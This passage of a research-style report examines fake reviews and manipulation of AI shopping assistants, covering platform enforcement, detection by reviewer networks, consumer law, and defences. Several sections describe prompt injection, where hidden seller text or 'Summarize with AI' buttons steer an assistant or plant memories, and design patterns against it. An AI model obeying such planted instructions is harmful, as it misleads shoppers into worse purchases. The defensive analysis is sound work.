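The provider of a general assistant that works across many stores has a stronger reason to resist manipulation. If it earns a commission on each purchase, two $35 humidifiers from stores with the same terms bring in the same amount, so it loses nothing by recommending the one from the honest seller. The assistant can also give a suspicious rating less weight without deleting anyone's review. Commissions can still bias its recommendations, for example towards more expensive products or stores that pay higher commissions.

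A rough calculation shows how much filtering might be worth to such a provider. Suppose it earns a 2% commission, or 70 cents on the humidifier, and a typical shopper would otherwise bring it $20 in commissions over the next two years. If a bad purchase makes her five percentage points more likely to stop using the assistant, that purchase costs the provider a dollar. In Gandhi and colleagues' simulation, fake reviews add purchases equal to about 3.3% of all units sold. Preventing all of these purchases would therefore be worth about three cents per unit sold. This might pay for a few extra model queries to check the reviews, but not for a person to do it. The 2% and the five points are invented, and the result is proportional to each.

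A provider that charges users a subscription has a similar interest in keeping them, and it doesn't earn more when they buy something expensive. A provider that sells sponsored placements has conflicting incentives. It should want to block manipulation, because a seller who can win recommendations with a $5 rewrite or a hidden instruction has less reason to pay for a placement. But it also has a reason to let paid placements influence the assistant's answer, or at least to make them hard to tell apart from it.

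All of these incentives depend on shoppers noticing when an assistant has served them badly, and often they won't. If a humidifier starts leaking after three months, its owner will probably blame the manufacturer. She never saw the eleven other listings the assistant read, so she can't know that one of them was better. It is much easier to trace the harm back to the assistant when it recommends a cloned shop that takes her money and sends nothing, so providers probably have more to lose from recommending cloned shops than from recommending poor products.

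Competition between assistants could make resistance to manipulation more valuable. In Knapp's model, fake reviewers who face mostly trusting readers stick to extreme praise, which a wary reader can discount fairly easily. If most assistants took reviews at face value, a provider could stand out by building one that discounted such praise. As rivals copied it, sellers would switch to more moderate fake reviews, and the assistant would lose some of its advantage.

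## Platform enforcement: what reduced fake reviews and what could protect AI shoppers

Amazon gains little financially from removing fake reviews, but it still removes huge numbers of them, as do Google and other companies that host reviews. The number of reviews a company blocks is a poor guide to how many fakes it misses. Studies that tracked ratings or sales after a platform acted provide better evidence, but they cover only a few enforcement measures.

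### Counts of blocked reviews

Amazon blocked over 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022 (Themis, *Review Manipulation Patterns*) and reports blocking hundreds of millions in 2025. Google blocked or removed 240 million Maps reviews in 2024 (Google, *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*) and 292 million in 2025 (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*). The company-review site Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024 (TechInformed) and 7.8 million in 2025 (BriefGlance, *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Trust Signals to Boost Brand Visibility*).

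These totals grow when a filter improves or when people submit more fakes. *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content* reports that Google removed 55 million reviews in 2020, 20 million fewer than in 2019. Google attributed the drop to people going out less and writing fewer reviews, so it doesn't mean that the filter got worse. Google's other figures don't show whether its filter improved either, because the number of accounts it restricted fell from more than 900,000 in 2024 to 782,000 in 2025, while the number of blocked reviews rose by a fifth.

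A count of blocked reviews leaves out the fakes that the platform missed, which are the ones that affect shoppers. Google rejected a little over a fifth of the Maps reviews submitted in 2025 and published more than a billion, but these figures don't show how many of the published reviews were fake. Likewise, if the provider of an AI assistant announces how many hidden instructions it has blocked, that number won't include the ones it missed.

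### Deletion after the campaign

He et al. independently measured how many reviews Amazon deleted. They collected the reviews of the products in their Facebook sample every day and checked which were still up at the end of the study. On average, Amazon had deleted 43% of a product's reviews.

The deletions seem well targeted. Deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars, compared with 4.24 for the others. They were also longer and had nearly twice as many photos, which is what sellers ask paid reviewers for. Gandhi and Hollenbeck estimated that 54% of the reviews on products like these are fake. If that share applies here and every deleted review was fake, Amazon eventually removed about four fifths of the fake reviews.

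But Amazon was slow to delete the reviews. The median delay after posting was 53 days and the mean was over 100, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. Most deletions came within two months of the first Facebook post, by which time the seller had usually made the extra sales. The best evidence that deletion can undermine a campaign is the purge of March 2020, when Amazon deleted reviews without its usual delay.

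An assistant could partly offset Amazon's delay in deleting reviews by ignoring reviews until they are, say, 53 days old. Amazon would then have removed half of the reviews it eventually deletes before the assistant could count them. The assistant would have to ignore recent complaints as well as recent praise, or a rival's fake complaints would count immediately while honest praise would not. This would hurt new products and shoppers who need to know that a product has recently got worse.

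Deleting reviews also doesn't correct ratings that have already been copied to other sites. If a magazine article ranks a humidifier by its 4.6-star Amazon rating, and Amazon later deletes enough reviews to lower the rating to 4.3, a general assistant that reads the article still gets the 4.6 figure. Checking the current rating on the store's site would fix this, if the store gives the assistant access.

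### Verified purchases

Requiring a purchase makes fake reviews more expensive, and the comparison of TripAdvisor with Expedia suggests that it deters some businesses. On Amazon, sellers largely get around this requirement by refunding reviewers through PayPal, because Amazon can't see those payments.

In the Facebook sample, 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted carried the "Verified Purchase" label, compared with 96% of those that stayed up. An assistant that ignored every unverified review of these products would therefore discard 2% of the deleted reviews and 4% of the others. The share of later-deleted reviews among those it still used would rise from 43% to about 43.5%.

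Verification looks more useful across Amazon as a whole. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) found strong signs of coordinated recruitment for about one in eight verified five-star Amazon reviews from 2023, and for nearly one in five of all five-star reviews. Such signs must therefore be much more common among unverified reviews. If nine in ten five-star reviews are verified, these figures imply that roughly three quarters of the unverified ones show such signs.

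An assistant should give unverified praise less weight, which is easy to do and reduces the effect of the cheapest fakes. It shouldn't treat a "verified" label as proof of honesty. An assistant that places orders could also ask its own users a month later whether the humidifier they bought leaks. Sellers would find it harder to choose who answers, although they could still pay people to buy through the assistant and lie.

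### Shared reviewers and sudden bursts

Paid reviewers tend to work for more than one seller. The consumer organisation Which? used a fake business called Gold Lion Labs to investigate reviews on Facebook, and found that everyone who reviewed it had also given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon. Honest customers of two unrelated businesses would rarely overlap like this.

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, turned this into a detection method. They drew a network in which each point is a product and a line joins two products that have a reviewer in common. Two measures proved most useful:

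- **The clustering coefficient** looks at all the products linked to a given product and asks how many pairs of them are also linked to each other.
- **Eigenvector centrality** is high for products that share reviewers with other products that are themselves well connected.

The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the products in their sample and tested it on the rest. About 43% of the test products had sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook.

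| Evidence used | Correct overall | Buyers of fake reviews caught | Other products cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 82.1% | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Only the two best network measures | 81.2% | 78.7% | 83.2% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 81.1% | 74.8% | 85.8% |
| Words in the reviews | 77.0% | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| Everything | 86.0% | 83.2% | 88.1% |

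Detection based on the words alone missed nearly half of the products that bought fake reviews. This fits the finding that people and language models can't tell machine-written reviews from real ones by reading them. A paid reviewer can also easily change her wording once she learns which phrases attract attention. A seller would have more trouble leaving the network of shared reviewers, because he would have to find people who review for hardly anyone else.

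A platform doesn't need a list of known cheats to use the method. The researchers used a standard algorithm to sort 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups. Two of these groups held only about 2,200 products (3.4% of the total), but they included about 70% of the products that the classifier flagged as suspicious. A team of investigators could check that many products. The test is partly circular, because the classifier and the grouping both used network data.

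The timing of reviews is almost as informative as the network. Overgoor and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews were for products whose sellers had been seen recruiting reviewers on Facebook. Using only public data, their method also identified 92.2% of the reviewers already known to have been recruited. Google is starting to act on bursts. When a business on Maps suddenly receives many spam reviews, Google removes them, pauses new reviews and shows a banner explaining why.

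An assistant could give less weight to reviews that arrive in a burst, but a mild discount does little. Take a product with 45 reviews averaging 4.4 stars, whose seller buys nine five-star reviews in a week. If the assistant counts each of the nine as half a review, the average is:

(45 × 4.4 + 4.5 × 5) / 49.5 = 4.45

The paid reviews had raised the average to 4.5, so the discount removes only half the gain. If the assistant then rounds to one decimal place, the result is 4.5 again and the discount has no effect. The assistant should therefore use exact averages and ignore most of the reviews in a suspicious burst, although a sale or a popular video can also produce a burst of honest reviews.

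Sellers can avoid bursts of reviews by buying one a week. Each review would stay up for as long as before, so a patient seller would lose little, but a seller whose sales are falling would have to wait longer for the reviews to help. Giving less weight to bursts and checking for shared reviewers work better together, because spreading out the purchases doesn't hide who wrote the reviews.

Assistants should be more careful about rejecting reviews that sound machine-written, since honest buyers use chatbots too. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) used TripAdvisor reviews to test such text in a conventional recommendation system. Models trained on human reviews did best, but those trained on AI-written versions did better than models with no review text. Discarding every review that sounds machine-written would therefore lose useful information.

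### Penalties that outlast the campaign

Detecting fake reviews doesn't deter sellers unless it has consequences for them. The products in the Facebook sample kept their improved search positions even after Amazon had deleted many of their reviews. Amazon may not have intended this, since search positions tend to change slowly, but it could have imposed a strong penalty by lowering them.

In their network study, He and colleagues recommend moving suspected products down the search results instead of banning their sellers. A ban would seriously harm an honest seller whom the classifier flagged by mistake. Bans would also give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their rivals' products to get those rivals banned.

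Mistakes would be common. Suppose sellers buy fake reviews for 50 of every 1,000 products. Using all the evidence, the classifier would catch about 42 of those products, but it would also flag 113 of the 950 without bought reviews, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong. The real error rate may be lower, since some of the "other" products in the test could have had bought reviews that the researchers missed. A platform can reduce these mistakes by acting only on the most suspicious cases, but it would then miss more products with fake reviews.

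The natural equivalent for an assistant is to mark down the ratings of suspected products. Taking off a tenth of a star would cancel the effect of the nine paid reviews in the example. But the same markdown would lower an honest product's selection share with Claude Sonnet 4 from 10% to 6.4% if the product were flagged by mistake. Removing only the reviews that look bought is fairer, because an honest product loses just a few reviews.

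An assistant could also refuse to recommend a product for some time after its seller is caught, but today that would be a weak threat. The seller of the flimsy $25 product earns $128 a week and nets about $135 from the nine reviews. If 3% of his sales come through assistants, losing all of them costs him less than $4 a week, so the exclusion would have to last 35 weeks to cancel his gain, even if he were certain to be caught. A drop in search position that cut his sales by a fifth would cancel it in a little over five weeks.

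If assistants influence 20% of purchases and respond as strongly to ratings as GPT-4.1, the seller would clear $268, and the exclusion would need to last about ten and a half weeks. That penalty is realistic if providers recognise the product when it returns under a new name, which they could do by comparing photos, addresses and reviewers. Each provider controls only part of the 20%, so several would need to share their findings.

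### Public warnings

Yelp's public alerts stay on a business's page for 90 days. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* examines 4,963 businesses that received alerts between 2012 and 2023. About two thirds of the alerts were for suspicious activity, such as many positive reviews from one internet address, and the rest were for offering payment for reviews.

The study compares new ratings of these businesses with ratings of other businesses on Yelp, allowing for lasting differences between businesses. The alerted businesses' ratings began to rise nearly four years before the alert and were 0.32 stars too high six months before it. They returned to normal in the quarter of the alert and showed no clear difference overall for the next three years.

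This is a much better result than Amazon's deletions achieved, but the alert may not have caused all of it. Yelp also removed the offending reviews from the rating, which would lower it even without an alert. Yelp presumably acted when fraud was most visible, and some of these businesses might have stopped soon anyway. Ratings for those caught for suspicious activity were also slightly elevated again in three of the later quarters, by 0.07 to 0.10 stars, so a few may have gone back to buying reviews.

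An experiment with 303 people separates the effect of the warning from that of the removal. Everyone saw the same café page, but some saw a warning first. On a seven-point scale, the warning lowered interest in the café from 4.8 to 4.3 and raised opinions of Yelp's integrity from 4.5 to 5.2. It also reduced the share of people who opened at least one review from 78% to 65%.

Platforms can also leave the fake reviews they detect on display. Ananthakrishnan, Li and Smith (2020), in *A Tangled Web*, combined experiments with Yelp data and found that people trust a review site more when it shows fraudulent reviews alongside the others than when it censors them. INFORMS's *New Research Says Displaying Fake Reviews Increases Consumer Trust in Review Platforms* puts the increase at 80%. This gives platforms a reason to be open about the fakes they catch, though more trust doesn't necessarily mean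 less fraud.

An assistant could use labelled fakes even better than people can. When Amazon deletes nine reviews, an assistant that arrives later sees a product with 45 reviews and no sign that any were removed. If Amazon moved the nine to a separate list, the assistant could leave them out of the average, treat the seller's other products with more suspicion and tell the shopper why. It could also remember an alert after the 90 days are up. The label has to be in the data the assistant receives, since an agent that reads a product feed won't see a banner on the page.

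General warnings are less promising. In *Five Stars Only*, Osborne concludes that public awareness campaigns about fake reviews have little effect. Warning a model about fake reviews might fail in the same way, because the model would still need a way to identify them.

### Action against brokers

Platforms also take action against the people who organise the trade in fake reviews. In 2022, Amazon reported more than 23,000 groups with over 46 million members and followers, and took legal action against 147 brokers, according to Themis. In 2025, Amazon's legal actions shut down more than 100 websites involved in fake reviews and other scams.

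Facebook periodically deleted the fake-review groups that He and colleagues were following in 2020, but new ones soon appeared, so a lasting effect is hard to find. Facebook has also been slow to act on reports. After Which? reported 29 profiles of fake reviewers, Facebook removed 18 at first and the rest only after more pressure, over a month after the first report.

The price of a fake review would be a better measure of success than the number of groups closed. If enforcement made reviewers scarce or nervous, sellers would have to pay them more. In the Facebook sample, 85% of products carried no commission, which suggests reviewers were plentiful. A platform could track these offers monthly and publish the average.

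Fake-review brokers have close equivalents in the market for manipulating assistants, including GEO agencies and the makers of "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant a memory in the assistant. Shutting these down would probably achieve even less than shutting down review brokers, who need time to recruit people, because anyone can copy the few lines of code behind a button.

### Keeping untrusted text apart from instructions

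Hidden instructions work because a language model reads the shopper's request and the seller's text in the same way. Providers can train models to resist such instructions or add a filter that looks for them, but neither offers a guarantee. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose limiting what an assistant can do once it has read untrusted text. They describe six ways to build this in, and the one they match to product recommendation is called map-reduce. For the humidifier, it could work like this:

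1. The assistant gives each listing and its reviews to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and can't see the other listings.
2. Each copy fills in a fixed form with, for example, the price, the noise in decibels and the share of reviewers who mention leaks.
3. Ordinary software checks that the form contains only numbers or permitted words.
4. The assistant compares the forms without ever reading the sellers' text.

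With this design, a seller's instruction to ignore all other humidifiers reaches only the copy that reads that seller's page. In experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, hidden text on one camera's page made Bing recommend a rival camera less often, which this design would prevent. It would also stop several competing instructions from spoiling the whole answer.

The seller can still use a hidden instruction to make the copy that reads his listing report 20 decibels instead of 40, but he gains little because he could have claimed 20 decibels openly. Map-reduce gives no protection against fake reviews, since a copy that treats them as real will report few leaks. It also takes more calls to the model (13 instead of one for a dozen listings, though the calls are shorter), and the assistant loses anything that doesn't fit on the form, such as a thoughtful comparison by an experienced buyer.

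A second pattern, plan-then-execute, is useful when an assistant also makes the purchase. Before it reads any listing, the assistant decides on its steps, such as searching for humidifiers, comparing them and buying one for under $35, and it can't change them later. A seller's text can then influence which humidifier it buys but can't add a second purchase. If the plan also sets the delivery address, the text can't change that either.

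Neither pattern helps when the malicious text is part of the user's own request, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons. The assistant then needs a different rule, such as asking the user before it stores any new memory about a company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people asked to confirm too many actions get tired and approve unsafe ones, so providers should ask only before lasting changes and large payments.

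The argument for these designs is based on what each part of the system can access, and ten case studies support it. A shopping assistant built this way would still need testing to measure how often it picks a worse product because it has less information.

### Shuffled listings and regular audits

Some weaknesses don't need a malicious seller, such as the position bias that the models in ACES showed even when told to ignore position.

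Changing the input works better than changing the instruction. Taking the median result across ten random orders, as Nimase and colleagues did, reduces the effect of position but requires ten times as many readings. If that is impractical, the assistant could shuffle the listings once. Its choice would still depend partly on luck, but sellers could no longer buy a better place within the list. They could still gain from being among the dozen listings the assistant reads, so the assistant should sometimes include products from further down the results.

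Filters for manipulative descriptions need regular checks too. Nimase and colleagues set their AI judge to flag 5% of the honest descriptions in four collections of products. The same setting flagged 43% of the honest descriptions in a fifth collection. A store that copied the setting from another catalogue could punish honest sellers for the way people in their trade usually write.

Providers could run audits like the price-equivalent tests after every model update, since these take only 1,152 short queries per claim. They could share some of the work, because the methods that worked best on one model generally worked best on the others (rank correlations between the four language models in the benchmark were 0.84 to 0.94). But the size of the effect varied widely, so each provider would have to measure it on its own model. Generally improving the description, for example, raised a product's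 rank 3.4 times as much with Mistral-7B as with GPT-4o-mini.

An audit only finds weaknesses, and there seems to be no evidence yet that regular audits have reduced manipulation. Publishing the results would let shoppers compare assistants, which might push providers to improve. It would also show sellers which tactics work, so a provider should fix the worst weaknesses before publishing.

### Who can read the reviews

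Most of these defences need more than an average rating. An assistant needs the dates of reviews to discount a burst, and reviewers' histories across many products to find shared reviewers. Amazon restricts automated reading of its reviews, partly by showing suspected bots only eight reviews per product and removing the tools for sorting and filtering them.

The limit has also affected human shoppers. TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews after mistaking them for AI bots* (2026) describes a long-standing customer, Fred Hall, who lost access to reviews while researching a dehumidifier. He used no AI tools but liked to read a lot of reviews, especially the bad ones. Amazon restored his access several days after he appealed. The company calls such cases isolated and won't say what triggers the limit, but people who read reviews carefully seem especially likely to be mistaken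 for bots.

Eight reviews are far too few to detect a network. Suppose two humidifiers have 54 reviews each and share five paid reviewers. An assistant that sees eight random reviews of each can expect to find this many of the five on both pages:

5 × (8/54)² ≈ 0.11

It would detect the connection in only about one such pair in ten. This limit would equally hamper the regulators, journalists and consumer groups who, as Overgoor and colleagues suggest, could use public data to check Amazon's claims.

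Amazon went to court against Perplexity, accusing its Comet browser of disguising automated shopping as human activity, and won a preliminary injunction that blocked Comet's shopping tool from Amazon's site. Amazon hasn't said whether the dispute is connected to the limit on reviews, but it has legitimate reasons to restrict bots, which can copy its data or overload its site.

A general assistant that is blocked from Amazon has to rely more on forums, ranking articles and review sites where people can post without buying anything. Sellers can plant praise most cheaply on these sites. Amazon also has many fake reviews, but each one usually costs the seller a refund and has a fair chance of eventually being removed.

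Amazon can check reviews for its own assistant, Rufus, against private account and order data that outsiders can't see. Companies that make general assistants have a stronger incentive to detect fake reviews but much less data to do it with.

Amazon could narrow this gap without opening its pages to every bot by adding a few fields to the data it shares about each product, such as the number of reviews per week, the number of reviews Amazon has deleted and an average rating that excludes suspicious reviewers. It already belongs to a coalition of companies that share methods for detecting fake reviews, according to Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience*. Letting assistant providers check products through a similar arrangement would cost Amazon little, but it would help the outside agents that Amazon has been trying to keep off its site.

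## Laws and disclosure rules, and whether they reach AI recommendations

Secretly paying for five-star reviews is illegal in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and the maximum fines are far larger than what a typical seller earns from the reviews. But regulators have brought few cases, and legislators wrote the laws with human readers in mind. If a seller deceives only an AI model, and the model then picks a worse product for its user, it isn't always clear whether the seller has broken the law.

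### What the rules forbid

The main US law on reviews is a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, 16 CFR Part 465, which took effect on 21 October 2024. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to suspected offenders, includes the rule's full text. Section 465.2 forbids businesses from writing or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. It also forbids sellers from buying such reviews of their own products if they knew or should have known that the reviews were false. Section 465.4 forbids businesses from offering anything of value for reviews that express a particular sentiment.

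Section 465.4 of the FTC's rule on reviews best fits the Facebook groups where sellers refund buyers for five-star reviews. FTC staff explain that section 465.2 covers misstated experiences, not mere opinions, and a reviewer who buys a product and falsely says she loves it has misstated only an opinion. The seller still violates section 465.4 by making her refund depend on a five-star review. The staff say that paying for five-star reviews breaks the rule even if the payment is disclosed.

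Brokers and advertising agencies can be liable under the rule, but ordinary reviewers can't. A shop that merely hosts reviews isn't liable for fakes it didn't write or buy, and the rule doesn't require it to look for them. Courts can impose civil penalties of up to $53,088 for each knowing violation. Only the government can sue under the rule, so honest sellers, who lose the most from fake reviews, have to wait for the FTC to act or sue under another law.

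The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) requires companies that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep out fakes, a duty Amazon doesn't have under the US rule. The Act's consumer rules took effect on 6 April 2025, according to the law firm BCLP's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews* (2026). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces them, and its *Fake and misleading reviews* summarises the banned practices, which include fake reviews, paid reviews without a clear label, hidden negative reviews and misleading star ratings.

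The CMA can decide without going to court that a company has broken the law. It can then fine the company up to 10% of its global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher.

EU law resembles the UK's. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, bans outright submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews to promote a product. It also bans claiming that reviews come from real buyers without taking reasonable steps to check. National authorities enforce the directive. When several of them act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned.

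### Enforcement up to December 2026

The FTC was slow to start enforcing the rule. According to *Seeing Stars* (Dudukovich, 2026), a lawyer's account of the rule's first 18 months, the only notable activity in the first year or so was a set of warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025. The letters gave each company five business days to describe what it would change.

In April 2026, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that they rewarded customers for five-star reviews, had employees post fake ones, and used fake social media profiles to praise the product. In May, the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company. According to the FTC, the company created thousands of online listings for home-repair firms that didn't exist and posted fake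 five-star reviews to dilute real customers' one-star complaints.

The largest sum came in November, when the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations about its reviews, shipping times and the origin of its cotton, without admitting liability (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The order forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews. The money will compensate customers and covers all the allegations, not only those about reviews.

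In the UK, the CMA dealt with the large platforms first. Google and Amazon each gave it undertakings, or formal promises, in 2025. Taylor Wessing (2026) dates Google's to January and says they include sanctions on businesses that benefit from fake reviews. The CMA says the two companies' changes include better systems for finding and removing fakes, tough sanctions for repeat offenders and easier ways to report a review. Under the new regime, a company that breaks its undertakings can be fined up to 5% of global turnover, but Google and Amazon gave theirs after investigations under the older regime, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* (2026).

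The CMA opened its first formal cases on fake reviews under the DMCC Act in March 2026, against five companies, and had reached no conclusions when it announced them. The case closest to the Facebook trade concerns Pasta Evangelists, which may have offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews on delivery apps. The company's turnover was £33.2 million in 2024, so a 10% fine would be about £3.3 million. Two other cases concern the star ratings themselves, so they are more relevant to an assistant that reads only the average rating. The CMA is examining whether Just Eat's system inflated some restaurants' and grocers' ratings, and whether Autotrader's ratings left out one-star reviews that its review supplier, Feefo, had moderated.

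By October 2026, the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers, settled seven cases and imposed fines of over £11.8 million (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*). These totals cover consumer law in general, including cases about airlines and parking, so they are weak evidence of how costly fake reviews have become.

### Whether the laws reduced fraud

None of these official figures measures fraud. The closest comes from a CMA sweep of more than 100 companies that publish reviews. The CMA sent advisory letters to 54 of them, and 90% made changes, but a publisher can rewrite its policy without blocking any more fake reviews. These figures therefore don't show that any law has reduced the number of fake reviews.

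When Osborne described the Facebook trade in October 2026, the US rule had been in force for two years and the UK's for 18 months. But the trade might have been larger without them.

A before-and-after study could use the laws' different starting dates. Researchers could count weekly recruiting posts for products on Amazon's American, British and Canadian sites, and record the commissions sellers offer. If the UK Act worked, posts for the British site should have fallen relative to the others after April 2025, or commissions should have risen. But Amazon also gave undertakings to the CMA in 2025, so it would be hard to separate the law's effect from that of Amazon's own changes.

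The US penalties are large enough to deter sellers who expect to pay them. The seller of the $25 product makes a profit of about $135 from his nine fake reviews. The maximum penalty for nine violations is $477,792, so a chance of roughly one in 3,500 of paying it would cancel his gain.

The seller's actual chance of facing a case is probably far lower. If sellers buy reviews for about 200,000 products a year, as the volume of Facebook posts in 2020 loosely suggested, they did so for about 400,000 in the rule's first two years. Even five cases against such sellers would mean a risk of about one in 80,000 per product. The estimate of 200,000 would have to be more than 20 times too high to change the conclusion.

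Fines would also be difficult to collect, because most of the traceable sellers in the Facebook groups were in China, where a small company can ignore an American court and open a new account. Amazon, Google and Shein can't easily leave the markets where they earn their revenue. The laws may therefore have more effect through large platforms than through fines on sellers who buy reviews, so it is a significant gap that the US rule doesn't require platforms to screen reviews.

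### Reviews and claims that only a model reads

The seller has broken the law even if only an assistant ever reads his nine fake reviews. Section 465.4 prohibits providing a reward for five stars, regardless of who reads the reviews. The UK and EU bans on commissioning fake reviews also don't require proof that anyone relied on the reviews. The US definition of a consumer review includes a star rating without any text, which may be all that an assistant receives.

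Praise outside review sites is harder to classify. Under the US rule, a consumer review must appear on a website at least partly dedicated to consumer evaluations, so praise in a gardening forum thread may not qualify. It could instead be a testimonial, which is a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects a customer's experience. But if a seller puts invented praise in a data file that only AI agents open, no consumers will read it and believe it, and it might fall outside both definitions.

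The rule is clearer about "best humidifier" articles. Section 465.6 forbids sellers from presenting a website they control as an independent source of opinions on the kind of product they sell. FTC staff say this also applies to a company that invents a quality seal and awards it to its own products, so a seller who creates a fake "tested by experts" badge for assistants to read would also risk violating the section.

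A false popularity claim in a listing, such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers", isn't a review, so the US rule's ban on fake reviews doesn't cover it. The rule also bans fake indicators of influence, such as bought followers, but only on social media. The FTC would therefore have to rely on the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices. If people can read the listing too, the FTC wouldn't have to show that deceiving an AI model counts as a deceptive practice.

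In the US, however, a seller risks less money by telling this kind of lie. The reviews rule exists partly to let the FTC seek civil penalties in federal court, as Dudukovich points out. The FTC usually can't get those penalties for a first offence under the general ban, so a seller who buys nine reviews risks far more than one who invents 10,000 customers at no cost. The UK has no such difference, because the CMA can impose the same maximum fine for fake reviews and other misleading claims.

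### Hidden instructions and the shopper behind the model

Rules against false claims and fake reviews are poorly suited to hidden instructions, which are commands to the model and may contain no false statements.

The shopper can still be misled. If the assistant only advises her, she acts on a recommendation that looks like a fair comparison. The seller has deceived her through an intermediary, much as if he had bribed a magazine's reviewer.

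The Premium Home Service case is a partial parallel to manipulating AI recommendations. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Meador (2026) says the defendants "gamed search engine results" to divert people from honest repair firms. But those people then saw the invented names and reviews themselves, so a court could find against the company without deciding whether manipulating the search results was illegal by itself.

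Full delegation raises a harder problem, because the shopper reads nothing misleading before the purchase. The general tests in UK and EU law depend on whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that she wouldn't have taken otherwise. The purchase is arguably her decision, since the assistant acts on her instructions and spends her money. One could also argue that she decided only to delegate, before the seller influenced anything. The first argument seems stronger, because the second would leave shoppers with the least protection when they depend on the assistant most, but a court could read the wording differently.

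Even if the decision is the shopper's, a court would have to choose whether to judge a seller's claim by whether it would mislead a person or an AI model. Boasts such as "world-class" are usually lawful because ordinary people discount them, but some models don't. Keeping the human standard lets sellers lawfully exploit weaknesses that only models have, while under a model standard, a lawful claim could become illegal because a provider updated its assistant.

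Under the US rule, when a practice targets a specific audience, such as children or the elderly, a disclosure has to be clear to members of that group. As a compromise, a regulator could similarly treat people who shop through assistants as a specific audience and ask whether the practice was likely to mislead them through the tools they normally use.

The FTC Act also bans unfair practices, which the FTC can prove without showing that anyone was deceived. It must show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Shoppers can't avoid text they can't see, and hidden text has no obvious benefit to anyone except the seller. Substantial injury is harder to prove because a slightly worse product costs each shopper little, but the FTC can add up small losses across many people. An unfairness claim looks better suited to hidden instructions than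 a deception claim.

A regulator that wanted to test these arguments could bring a case against one of the 31 companies that Microsoft found trying to plant memories in people's AI assistants. These were legitimate businesses, so they would be much easier to pursue than an anonymous seller.

### What regulators have said about AI agents

The CMA has been the most explicit. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) says that the technology's effects on consumers' decisions matter more than its novelty. The CMA considers it likely to be unlawful for an agent to steer or mislead people in ways that harm their economic interests. This supports a broad reading of the law, but it concerns the behaviour of the agent and the business behind it rather than that of a seller who tampers with someone else's agent.

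The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. It advises businesses to test and monitor their agents and fix problems quickly. The guidance doesn't discuss sellers who deceive an agent, but the same principle could make a retailer responsible when they do. If hidden text in a listing led a retailer's assistant to mislead customers, and the retailer knew and did nothing, the CMA could pursue the retailer. That might be more effective than looking for the seller, and it would give retailers a reason to build defences that currently bring them little profit.

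When Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) repeated that consumer law applies to personal agents. Companies must give people clear information about such products and fair terms. The CMA had already written to ministers about personal agents on 16 November, jointly with the data protection, financial and communications regulators. The law firm Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* observes that the CMA has so far focused on research and guidance, which is understandable for such new technology but leaves the difficult questions unanswered.

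### Paid placement in an assistant's answer

In paid placement, a seller pays the assistant's provider to recommend its product. If the provider presents the recommendation as impartial, it misleads the user, so there is no need to decide whether a model can be deceived.

The US reviews rule hardly applies to AI recommendations, because its only disclosure requirements concern company insiders. The general ban on deception applies, and FTC staff warn that influencers who hide their relationships with brands may violate it. Failing to disclose that an assistant's recommendation is paid for seems at least as misleading. Section 465.6 of the reviews rule might also apply if a retailer claimed that its assistant gave independent opinions while the assistant promoted the retailer's own brand.

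The UK and EU rules are more specific. The CMA guidance includes the example of an agent that finds the cheapest deals for customers. The business running it should disclose how much of the market the agent has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The EU's list of practices that are always unfair includes giving search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology the trader uses to present them. A request to a chatbot for a quiet humidifier looks very much like a search query, so an undisclosed paid recommendation should count as an unfair practice.

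A label in an AI assistant's answer disclosing a paid recommendation works only if someone reads it. When the assistant completes the order alone, the provider would have to disclose the payment either before the shopper delegates the purchase or on the receipt, when it is too late to influence the decision. Asking the shopper to approve the final order would solve this, and most people seem to want that step.

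### The cost of an honest label

Advertising labels can also influence AI shoppers. When Allouah and colleagues randomly added "Sponsored" labels to listings in their mock shop, all three models became less likely to choose the labelled products. The example in the table is a product in the bottom row of the shop page with a selection share of 10%. The table's last three rows are calculated from the published coefficients.

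| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position, "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
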